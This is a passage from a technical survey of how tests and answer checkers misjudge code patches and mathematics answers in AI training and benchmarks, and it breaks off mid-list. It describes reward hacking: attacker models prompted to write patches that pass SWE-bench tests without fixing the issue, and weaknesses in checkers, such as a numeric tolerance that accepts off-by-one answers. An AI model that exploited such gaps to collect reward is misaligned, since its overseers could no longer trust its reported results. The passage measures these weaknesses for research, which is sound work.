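Most of the recent audits concern larger tasks. SWE-bench takes each task from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The policy receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The tests come from the maintainers' fix. With the patch applied, the code must pass the tests that failed before the fix and still pass those that passed before it. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024.

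*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many of these tasks are hackable, meaning that their tests accept at least one wrong patch. The audit took the first 50 tasks in the dataset, which come from two projects, and dropped one because its reference solution failed in Rajan's setup. For each of the remaining 49, an attacker model saw the issue, the tests the fix had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which the prompt labelled as the fix to avoid. The attacker proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches that the attacker rated at least 7 out of 10 for confidence.

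With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, covering 14 tasks. The first version of the paper counted all 14 as hackable (28.6%). But on three of those tasks, the only passing patches were the reference solution, apart from one trivial difference in wording. Those patches solve the issue, so they should pass. The November 2026 version counts 11 tasks (22.4%).

A model told to write a wrong patch can still write a correct one, and the test result is the same in both cases, so each passing patch has to be run alongside the reference solution before it counts as an exploit. Rajan first compared the text of each patch with the reference to catch copies. Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote a script for each task that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of them the issue describes. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference solution, discarded any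 input whose result varied, and ran it once on each patch. Of the 20 patches that remained after the text comparison, two gave the same results as the reference and 18 differed.

Rajan repeated the attack three times with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three more times with the reference solution left out of the prompt. The table gives the share of the 49 tasks that count as hackable under three rules. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over runs.

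| Attacker | A patch passes the tests | It also behaves differently from the reference | The difference shows on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, no reference shown | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests are the same in every row, but the rate in the middle column ranges from 22.4% to 57.8% depending on the attacker. The rate also rises with the number of attempts. Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each run, but 35 across all three runs, or 71% of all tasks.

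Copies of the reference made up 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches when it did not see the reference, compared with 6 of 141 when the prompt included the reference as a solution to avoid. Rajan offers two explanations. When a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the fix itself, and the model may also have memorised the public solution during training.

None of the three rules measures wrongness exactly. A patch that behaves differently from the reference may be a valid alternative fix, so the middle column can be too high. The right column avoids most of those cases but leaves out patches that fix the reported problem and break something else. Rajan read all of the passing Sonnet 4 patches and found hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), which falls between the two columns. Some handled only the values in the tests, while others were incomplete but sincere-looking repairs.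 Nobody read the 179 Sonnet 5.5 patches that differed from the reference.

### Whether hackable tasks raise leaderboard scores

If weak tests inflate scores, models should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Rajan tested this using the results of 134 public SWE-bench submissions. On the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run, the models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that human raters had judged equally difficult.

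This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 28 tasks are among the 32 on which the attacker got any patch through, right or wrong, and those 32 show nearly the same gap (27.1 points). If one model can pass a task, others usually can too. The hackable tasks did not differ clearly from random selections of the passable tasks (p = 0.09). When Rajan pooled the three attacker runs, tasks hackable in at least two of them did differ (p = 0.014). But 35 of the 39 tasks passable in some run were also hackable, which leaves very few to compare them with.

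The number of submissions adds little evidence, because all 134 faced the same 49 tasks. The 14 tasks from the paper's first version had a gap of 14.1 points, and 123 of the 134 models showed it. When Rajan removed the three tasks whose tests had accepted only the reference solution, the gap fell to 7.6 points. Random sets of the same number of tasks had a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

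### Wrong fixes in training data

Those experiments used tests for measurement, but Rajan also audited data selected for training with tests. The data came from SWE-smith, a collection of tasks whose developers insert bugs into working code. The developers released 5,016 attempts that they had used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. The training was supervised and involved no reinforcement learning, but a wrong patch that passed the tests still became a training example.

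Rajan extracted 3,973 of the patches and set aside 280 that matched the reference solution. From the rest, the audit probed one patch per task in 12 repositories and got a clear result for 873 of them:

- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes in the judgement of Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewed the 169.

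The model judged 18 of the others unclear and 91 harmless, for example because they differed only in ordering or formatting. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did. A second model, which did not see the earlier verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and judged another 32 wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both reviews must agree and 10.5% if either is enough.

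The same procedure gave a clear result for 485 patches from R2E-Gym, a training set of tasks from real code changes. Of these, 81 (16.7%) differed from the reference on an input the issue describes, and the reviewing model judged 26 (5.4%) to be wrong. In a sample of 384 successful attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, a newer set that Nvidia released, it judged 9 (2.3%) to be wrong.

These percentages approximate the wrong-pass share, w. They slightly overstate it for SWE-smith and R2E-Gym because the denominator leaves out patches that matched the reference. If such patches are as common in the audited repositories as in the whole set of extracted patches, including them lowers the figures to about 6.4% for SWE-smith and about 4.6% for R2E-Gym.

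### Judging a policy's passing patches

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for reinforcement learning in which hidden tests determine the reward. To measure how often those tests would reward wrong patches, they sampled eight patches for each of 512 tasks from Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, before training it. Of these, 1,854 distinct patches passed the tests.

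The audit counts a passing patch as wrong only if it meets two conditions. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, must both label it incorrect without seeing the tests or the reference solution. A script must then give the same output on the original code and the reference solution but a different output on the patch, which shows that the patch broke something that worked before.

By this rule, 484 patches (26.1%) were wrong. Another 37.3% were undetermined, because the two models did not both call them correct and no script confirmed an error. The rule cannot detect a patch whose only fault is being incomplete, because the original code and the reference solution behave differently on the unfinished part, so no qualifying script exists.

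The number of patches counted as incorrect depends heavily on how much evidence the rule requires. Claude labelled 705 of the patches incorrect (38%) and GPT labelled 1,088 (59%). Both labelled 656 incorrect (35%), and scripts confirmed 484 of those. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the confirmed cases without knowing the verdicts, and one judged 10 to be incorrect while the other judged 12. This suggests that about two-thirds to four-fifths of the confirmed cases are actually incorrect, although 15 cases are too few to estimate the share well.

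Even after that allowance, the rate is well above the one Rajan found in the SWE-smith data. The difference may come partly from the tasks and the rules, and partly from the policies, because a small untrained model probably writes more careless patches than the models that wrote the patches in the SWE-smith data. When Zhang and colleagues used the same tests as a reward, 87 of the 300 passing patches they sampled during training (29.0%) were wrong.

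Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, examined stronger models, including Claude Opus, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used the tests as a yardstick. Their tool audits one passing patch at a time:

1. A language model splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the existing tests cover.
2. It reads the patch and looks for requirements that the patch may violate.
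3. It writes a test for each suspected violation. The test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the patch.
4. A reviewing model compares the test with the task description, without using the reference solution to infer what the task requires, and rejects tests of behaviour that the description does not call for.

A patch counts as wrong if it fails at least one surviving test. The researchers make an exception when the description only implies a requirement and most of the models that passed the task skip it. TestJack then attributes the failure to the description instead of the patch. The researchers admit that this exception can also excuse real errors, because models may recognise a requirement and skip it, or may all misread the task in the same way.

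| Benchmark | Passing patches | Judged wrong | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% to 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% to 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% to 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% to 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% to 16.5% |

Across all five benchmarks, TestJack classified 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%) as wrong. The two highest rates come from benchmarks whose developers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited tests, although the SWE-Marathon rate covers only two tasks.

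Rajan found a far lower rate than TestJack's 43.5% on a later version of DeepSWE. The audit compared the behavior of 1,344 passing patches from five high-scoring models with that of the reference solution, on tasks that the maintainers had not already fixed or excluded. Of these patches, 542 (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement that the task states, which is close to TestJack's rate. But two models that screened the 542 both called only 47 of them wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of the 1,344, which Rajan describes as a lower bound. Part of the gap between the audits may be real, since they covered different models and versions of the benchmark, but most of it probably comes from how readily each audit treats a difference as an error.

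TestJack's results also depend on its settings. Yao and colleagues built a cheaper version that audits a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on the task's other passing patches. On the three benchmarks where they tried it, this version judged 63.6% of passing patches wrong, compared with 43.2% for the full audit. The full audit agreed with only about half of those verdicts. They attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, because a test that fairly rejects one patch may unfairly reject another that follows a reasonable reading of the same description.

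### Tests that reject correct solutions

These audits all look for wrong programs that pass, whereas OpenAI's audits looked mainly for correct programs that fail. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

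In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked functionality outside the description. One of these tasks came from a code change that resolved three issues, but its description covers only one. Another 5.1% had other problems.

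The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks in this audit. The figure is the share of reviewed tasks with a flawed test, not the share of correct patches that fail, so it isn't the false negative rate, β.

OpenAI found that memorisation can hide this kind of flaw. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required an option that the issue did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the release in which the project added that option. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Memorisation is therefore a plausible reason why Rajan's attacker so often returned the reference solution.

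OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026). An automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Agents under human supervision confirmed that 200 were broken (27.4%), while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). The benchmark's maintainers have since released a repaired version.

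The second audit also recorded tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agents found this problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers chose it as the most common problem for 9.4%. TestJack judged 29.2% of passing patches on the same benchmark wrong. The figures measure different things, but OpenAI's method probably also missed some weak tests, because its filter relied partly on traces of failed attempts and overly lenient tests produce no failures to investigate.

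Zhang and colleagues found the same error in SWE-Gym, where the tests determine the reward. Two models looked for assertions (individual checks within a test) that could reject a correct patch. For each assertion they flagged, a model wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference patch in the detail being checked, then ran the tests on it. On 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected an alternative that at least one of the models considered reasonable.

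In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the small model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. *The Verification Horizon* similarly reports more low-quality tasks among those its model never solved. A policy's failure on a difficult task is therefore weaker evidence that its patch is wrong than a failure on an easy one.

Human checks supported the verdicts about rejected fixes more strongly than those about wrong passes. The same two researchers examined 45 of the suspect assertions and agreed that, for 33 of them, neither the issue nor the repository determined what the assertion checks. Among 30 assertions that the audit had not flagged, one researcher reached that conclusion for three and the other for one.

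TestJack's figures show how many correct patches the tests would have to reject to offset the wrong ones they accept. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests accepted 805 of 1,000 patches and rejected 195. If TestJack is right that 61 of the accepted patches are wrong, and if 61 of the rejected ones (31%) are correct, the true accuracy is still 80.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, 219 of the 711 rejected patches would have to be correct, also 31%. If more than 31% of the rejected patches are correct, the benchmarks understate accuracy.

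OpenAI's audits do not show whether the share is that high, because they count broken tasks, not patches. Zhang and colleagues did count patches. They took 3,613 that had earned no reward during training on tasks with a flawed test, removed the flawed assertions where they could, and reran the tests. Of these patches, 706 (19.5%) passed. Nearly half of the flawed assertions remained, so more patches might have passed without them, although some of the 706 may be wrong in ways that the remaining tests do not detect.

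Yao and colleagues assume that the original tests never require more than the task description does. Their corrections can therefore only lower pass rates, even on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken.

### What an audit's rate applies to

A hackability rate depends on both the test suite and the attacker. Rajan recommends naming the attacker and repeating the runs, since a stronger model or more attempts can only add to the list of hackable tasks. The attacker also saw the tests and part of the reference solution, neither of which is shown to the policies in these benchmarks. Sonnet 5.5 reached 32.0% without the reference, which is closer to a policy's situation, but it still saw the tests and was instructed to cheat.

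The hackability rate also does not give α for a policy's own outputs. Suppose that half of a benchmark's tasks are hackable, and that the tests for those tasks accept 2% of a policy's wrong patches. If the policy writes equally many wrong patches on every task, α is 1%, although the hackability rate is 50%. There is a similar contrast on SWE-bench Verified, where Sonnet 5.5, acting as an attacker, found a wrong patch that passes for 57.8% of the tasks Rajan tested, while TestJack judged 7.6% of GPT-5.6's passing patches wrong. The share of passing patches that are wrong could move towards the attacker's rate if optimisation pushes the policy to find the same gaps in the tests.

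Most of the verdicts on both sides come from language models. Running two programs can show that they behave differently, but deciding which differences are errors takes judgement. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.58 between Rajan's two model reviewers of the SWE-smith patches and 0.50 between the models in the SWE-Gym audit. It was 0.86 between the two people who checked a sample of 30 SWE-Gym patches.

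Models also misjudge whether a suite fits its task. In *The Verification Horizon*, the best model judge was right about 76% of the suites it said matched their instructions, and it identified 87% of the suites that human annotators had labeled as matching. Rajan's attackers, probe writers and reviewers are all Claude models, so an error those models share could pass through every stage of the audit.

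## Audits of mathematical answer checkers

A final answer in mathematics is usually a number or a short expression, so checking one is simpler than testing a program. The checker still has to find the answer in the response and decide whether it means the same as the reference answer. Checkers that follow hand-written rules rarely accept a wrong answer but reject many correct ones. Language models used as judges can accept many wrong answers.

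### How each step can fail

As in the GSM8K example, a rule-based checker first extracts and normalises the final answer. The response passes if this answer matches the reference. If it doesn't, the checker may convert both answers to numbers and accept the response if the numbers are close enough. It may also use a symbolic algebra program, such as the Python library SymPy, to try to simplify the difference between the answers to zero. A time limit stops comparisons that take too long. Many checkers use only some of these steps.

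| Step | Reference answer | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | `\frac{1}{2}` | `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` | Wrongly rejected by a checker that does not look inside the box |
| String normalisation | `\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}.` | Wrongly rejected because of the full stop |
| Numeric comparison | 10,000 | 10,001 | Wrongly accepted under a relative tolerance |
| Symbolic simplification | 90° | 0.5π | Wrongly rejected, because the rules do not connect degrees with radians |
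| Time limit | 10^(10^10) | 10^10000000000 | No verdict if the program tries to write out ten billion digits |

The angle example comes from Huang and colleagues, and the time-limit example is invented. The other three come from an audit of four checkers.

### Rewriting the reference answers

Measuring a checker's errors normally requires someone to decide which answers are correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this step by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a line break. These rewritten answers are correct by construction, so any that the checker rejects are false negatives. The paper also uses rewrites that change the meaning, such as adding 1, and any of these that the checker accepts are false positives.

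The audit started from 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic and the rest came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math (a large collection of problems for reinforcement learning). Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite and collected 307,420 verdicts. The checkers ran directly on the rewritten answers and were not used to evaluate a policy or as a training reward.

Two of the four checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face. One reads answers written in LaTeX, the notation language models use for formulas, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third was the string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth tries an exact match, then a numeric comparison, then SymPy.

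Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct variants. Xin describes this as a spread on identical inputs, but the checkers were scored on different numbers of variants. The last column of the table gives each checker's acceptance rate, recalculated from Xin's figures, over all 31,266 correct variants, including kinds it does not claim to handle.

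| Checker | Variants it claims to handle | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade with SymPy | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 42% |

On the same inputs, the two best checkers perform equally well and the worst is further behind. The two Math-Verify configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the variants, so a study that names only the library does not identify which gold standard it used.

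Spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's rejections and 74.1% of the plain-expression configuration's. Both configurations rejected a fraction if a full stop or line break followed it. Hugging Face had reported that a standard evaluation program accepted only about 94% of reference answers when comparing each with itself, and blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin concludes that most of the problem is simple text cleaning.

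These shares depend partly on the choice of rewrites, because half of the variants (15,704) differed from the reference only in spacing or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of those variants and about 3% of the rest, so text cleaning is its main weakness. The plain-expression configuration rejected 50.0% of the spacing and punctuation variants, but also about 38% of the other variants it is supposed to handle. With a different mix of rewrites, spacing and punctuation would no longer dominate its errors.

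The cascade never rejected a correct variant, but it crashed on 12.7% of them while trying to read the answer. The crashes included all 634 sets and all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3. Counting these crashes as rejections adds them to ê, while dropping them removes some kinds of problem from a study's sample.

When Xin left out the synthetic answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. The string normaliser fell to 87.8%, slightly below the cascade, so its lead in the main results came from the synthetic answers. None of these percentages estimates 1 − β for a real policy, because models do not add stray line breaks or unreduced fractions at the rates Xin chose.

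### A tolerance that accepts off-by-one answers

Checkers use a numeric tolerance so that they can accept rounded answers, such as 0.33333 for 1/3. The cascade uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, so it accepts an answer x for a reference r if:

|x − r| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |r|

The checker permits a gap of up to 10⁻⁴ × r, where r is the reference answer, so an answer that is too high by 1 passes when r is at least 10,000. If the reference is 9,999, the largest permitted gap is 0.9999 and the checker rejects 10,000. If the reference is 10,000, the permitted gap is exactly 1 and it accepts 10,001. If the reference is one million, it accepts any answer within 100.

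Xin's results match this arithmetic. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers for references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 for references of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

Overall, the cascade accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers, which is the share of references in the sample that were 10,000 or more. The rate could be zero on grade-school problems with small answers and close to 100% on problems about company accounts.

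This error is systematic. If a policy makes an off-by-one mistake on a problem with a large answer, the checker accepts it every time, so drawing more samples does not reveal it. On real outputs, α is probably far below 100% even for large reference answers, since most wrong answers are off by more than one part in 10,000. Comparing whole numbers exactly would remove the error without affecting rounded decimals.

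### False negatives on real responses

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 8,000 real responses from four models by comparing them with the reference answers. On 1,000 of them, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human labels (Cohen's κ of 0.93).

On responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three rule-based checkers had the precision above 99% and average recall of 86% mentioned earlier. Recall fell to 78% on the harder problems of Skywork-OR1, so β was 22%. The rules did worse outside mathematics. Math-Verify recognised only 47% of the correct answers to a set of general science questions.

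Recall also depended on which model wrote the responses. Math-Verify's average recall was 0.92 on responses from the two reasoning models and higher on those from the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the rules misjudging answers to complex problems that only stronger models can solve. When a study compares two policies, the stronger one may therefore appear to exploit the reward model more than the weaker one does, only because the checker rejects more of its correct answers.

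*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 38.5% figure that Gupta and Joshi cite. The researchers sampled four responses to each of the more than 250,000 problems in a version of Big-Math and checked them with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker. They then gave two language models the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed the check. Both models judged 87,000 of these (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers examined 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models' judgment on only one.

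The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct, which an earlier section called v, although the paper's abstract describes it as a false negative in over 38% of model-generated responses. β is the 87,000 correct responses that were rejected divided by all the correct responses. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses. If Prime Verifier had accepted every response outside the rejections, and all of those were correct, β would be about 10%. The true figure is higher, because some responses had no boxed answer and some accepted answers may be wrong.

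The most common cause of these errors was natural language in the response or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. Spacing matters less here than in Xin's audit, because models also vary their wording. Xin therefore treats the error rates from the rewriting method as a lower bound on the rates for real outputs.

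Xu and colleagues also used Prime Verifier as a training reward, on 5,000 problems chosen to be difficult. According to the same pair of language models, an average of 20% of the responses during training were correct but received no reward.

Two other studies allow a comparison with the 38.5%. In one, Huang and colleagues report that when a baseline guessing at random labelled a rejected answer correct, it was right about 17% of the time. A random guesser's precision is about equal to the share of correct answers in the pool, so roughly 17% of the rejected answers were correct.

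The other figure comes from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They trained policies on a rule-based reward and used a small language model to recheck a random sample of the rejected responses. In two runs, the model overturned 23% and 27% of the rejections it checked, although some of those reversals may be mistakes.

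If the checker accepts no wrong answers, the true exploitation rate is ê(1 − v). With v between 0.17 and 0.385, the true rate is between 62% and 83% of the measured rate.

These values of v come from ordinary responses, but a good reward model selects mostly correct ones. Suppose the checker rejects 14% of correct outputs (β = 0.14) and accepts no wrong ones (α = 0). If 40% of the selected outputs are wrong, the measured rate is 48%, and 17% of the rejected outputs are correct. If only 5% are wrong, the measured rate is 18%, more than three times the true rate, and 73% of the rejected outputs are correct. False negatives therefore cause the largest relative error for the reward models that are hardest to exploit.

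### Problems with answers that are hard to check

Xu and colleagues also built a benchmark of 250 problems whose answers are hard to verify. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran several checkers on 750 responses to these problems from three models. The last column below applies the checkers' error rates to a hypothetical pool in which 20% of the outputs are wrong.

| Gold | α | β | Measured rate if e = 20% |
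|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule-based reward in verl | 0.3% | 89.9% | 92% |
| Math-Verify, as called by verl | 0.0% | 31.6% | 45% |
| Math-Verify, called directly | 1.6% | 61.4% | 69% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 6.3% | 50.5% | 59% |
| AceMath reward model, lowest threshold | 46.4% | 8.3% | 17% |
| AceMath reward model, highest threshold | 18.1% | 37.6% | 46% |

The standard mathematics reward in Verl, a widely used reinforcement learning library, missed nine in ten correct answers on this benchmark. Two ways of calling Math-Verify gave β values 30 percentage points apart on the same responses, so its configuration matters on real outputs as well as on Xin's rewrites.

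Xu and colleagues chose these problems because they are hard for checkers to grade, so the error rates are much higher than on ordinary problems. Many published datasets exclude such problems, which makes the checkers appear more accurate but limits what the exploitation studies cover.

AceMath is a learned reward model, and Tao and colleagues counted a response as accepted when its score reached a threshold. At the lowest threshold, AceMath accepted almost half of the wrong answers. If used as the gold standard, it would be the only one in the table to understate the exploitation rate in this pool.

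### Language models as judges

Cai and colleagues tested answer checkers on responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Their rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In one case it rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as the equivalent fraction 448/15625. A language model acting as judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

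The paper reports these as rates of 10.4%, 16.2% and 33.6%, but it divides by all 500 responses, so they are neither α nor β. If used as the gold for these responses, the rule would overstate the share of wrong answers by 10.4 percentage points. The judge would understate it by 17.4 points, because its 81 false negatives offset only part of its 168 false positives.

The counts also give lower bounds on α and β. At least 81 of the 500 responses were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the judge's α was at least 40%. At least 168 were wrong, so at most 332 were correct, and the rule's β was at least about 16%.

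Cai and colleagues say that the judge in their training setup was given the problem and the solution. If it was not given the reference answer here either, it had to work out itself whether the solution was right, which would help explain why it accepted so many wrong ones. They also cite false positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for other judges on responses that contained a misleading cue.

A judge that compares the response with a reference answer has an easier task. The trained verifier in the study by Tao and colleagues had an α of 6.3% and a β of 50.5%. By the formula for errors that cancel, it would understate the exploitation rate only if more than 89% of the outputs were wrong. Rule-based checkers almost always overstate exploitation because their α is close to zero. Whether a judge understates it depends on how lenient the judge is and how many outputs are wrong, and the largest understatements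 come from lenient judges applied to badly exploited reward models.

Huang and colleagues tested a rule-based checker followed by a language model that re-examines only the answers the checker rejects. With a small general-purpose reasoning model, this combination raised recall by about 3 percentage points and kept precision above 98%.

A verifier trained for the task did better on the rejected answers, with an average precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.86. If 17 of every 100 rejected answers are correct, it would recover about 15 of them, miss about 2, and wrongly accept about 2 others, so its count of correct answers would be nearly right.

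However, that accuracy applies to a fixed set of responses. In Huang and colleagues' training runs, a verifier's accuracy on such a set did not predict whether policies could exploit the verifier.

### Wrong answer keys

Huang et al. and Xu et al. labeled real responses by whether they agree with the reference answer, so their audits do not check whether the reference is correct. If the reference is wrong, even a checker that compares answers perfectly will reject every correct response to that problem and accept any response that gives the same wrong answer.

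Xu and colleagues noticed three questions with wrong reference answers while labelling responses, but they did not report how many keys they had checked, so an error rate can't be calculated. The closest figure is the 1.7% of re-solved GSM8K problems that still produced disagreement. Some of those disagreements may have come from ambiguous questions or the contractors' own mistakes, so 1.7% is only a rough guide to the share of wrong keys.

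An error of that size matters most when the true exploitation rate is low. Suppose 1.7% of keys are wrong, no wrong response matches a wrong key, and the checker is otherwise perfect. A true rate of 20% then appears as 21.4%, but a true rate of 2% appears as 3.7%, nearly double.

Drawing more samples does not correct for a wrong answer key, because all responses to a problem share the same key. Researchers can look for wrong keys by finding problems where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, then re-solving those problems by hand. If a model wrote the key, other models may make the same mistake, and this search would miss it.

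He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, describe an experiment that used answer keys to compute the training reward. They had excluded some hard problems because the extracted answer might not match the accompanying solution. When they added these back, the model learned slightly more slowly at first, but the difference over 900 training steps was negligible. They suggest that reinforcement learning can tolerate a small amount of noise in the answer keys, but they did not measure how many of the added keys were wrong.

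A policy can learn from correctly keyed problems even if the others give it misleading feedback. But wrong keys distort a measured exploitation rate, because correct responses to those problems count as exploitation for as long as the problems stay in the benchmark.

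## Right answers reached by guessing, recall or faulty reasoning

Even with a correct key and no comparison errors, an answer checker accepts some bad solutions because it checks only the final answer. One MATH problem asks how many integers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. Minerva, a language model that Google trained on scientific and mathematical text, cubed 25 and 250, took the logarithms of the results to be 4 and 7, and concluded that the range contains 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 cubes. It subtracted 4 from the 226 integers in the range and answered 222. The answer is right because the range contains four cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), but taking logarithms this way is not a valid way to count them. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of a false positive.

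A solution is unsound if its final answer is right but its reasoning does not establish that answer. When "correct" means that the whole solution holds up, the wrong-pass share, w, is the share of right answers that come from unsound solutions.

### The odds of a lucky guess

A response that picks its final answer at random from n possibilities is right with probability 1/n, and at least one of N such responses is right with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^N. The last row of the table applies to the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999.

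| Type of answer | 1 guess | 8 guesses | 256 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 99.6% | about 100% |
| Four options | 25% | 90% | about 100% |
| Last digit of a number | 10% | 57% | about 100% |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% |

The columns for repeated guesses matter when a study reports pass@N, for which one right answer among N responses is enough.

The single-guess column shows how much exploitation an answer key can hide. Suppose 20% of the solutions that a reward model accepts are worthless and end in a random answer. Some of those answers would be correct by chance, so the measured exploitation rate would be 10% on yes-or-no questions, 15% on questions with four options, and almost 20% on AIME problems.

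### Why real guesses beat random ones

Many competition problems have small whole numbers as answers, and models do not guess uniformly. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for the fewest weighings needed to identify one counterfeit among four coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model's plan started by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest, which gives little information because the sides would differ even if every coin were genuine. The model still gave the correct answer, 2.

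A guess can also exploit the structure of a problem. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* includes a problem about the largest possible coefficients of a quadratic whose values stay between −1 and 1 on an interval. The model assumed, without giving a reason, that the quadratic reaches those limits at both ends and in the middle. The extreme case does have that shape, so the answer was right.

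Some questions ask for a final answer that a wrong result can also produce. Competition problems often ask for p + q when the answer is a fraction p/q. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a wrong probability of 9/20 and a correct one of 7/22, both of which produce 29. In another case, a model needed only the integer part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847 and still gave the correct answer, 3.

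A model can also reach the right answer when its errors cancel. In an example from *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a reader is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model computed a speed of 60 − 90 = −30 pages an hour, dropped the minus sign, and divided the remaining 120 pages by 30 to get the correct answer of 4 hours.

If slightly informed guessing raises a model's chance of getting an AIME answer right from 0.1% to 1%, its chance of at least one right answer in 256 tries rises from 23% to 92%.

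### What people found when they read the solutions

Lewkowycz and colleagues used the answer key only to evaluate the model. They read responses from the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva to 100 MATH questions, 20 from each difficulty level. The share of right answers reached by unsound reasoning was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The average, weighted by the model's accuracy at each level, was 8%. The samples are small. If the 30% represents 6 solutions out of 20, its 95% interval runs from about 15% to 52%.

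They then looked for the right answers most likely to be lucky. With 256 responses per problem, at least one was right on 84.5% of problems, but the most common answer was right on only about 43%. Among the problems where the most common answer was wrong, 270 had exactly one response with the right answer. The researchers read 25 of those responses:

- 11 were sound.
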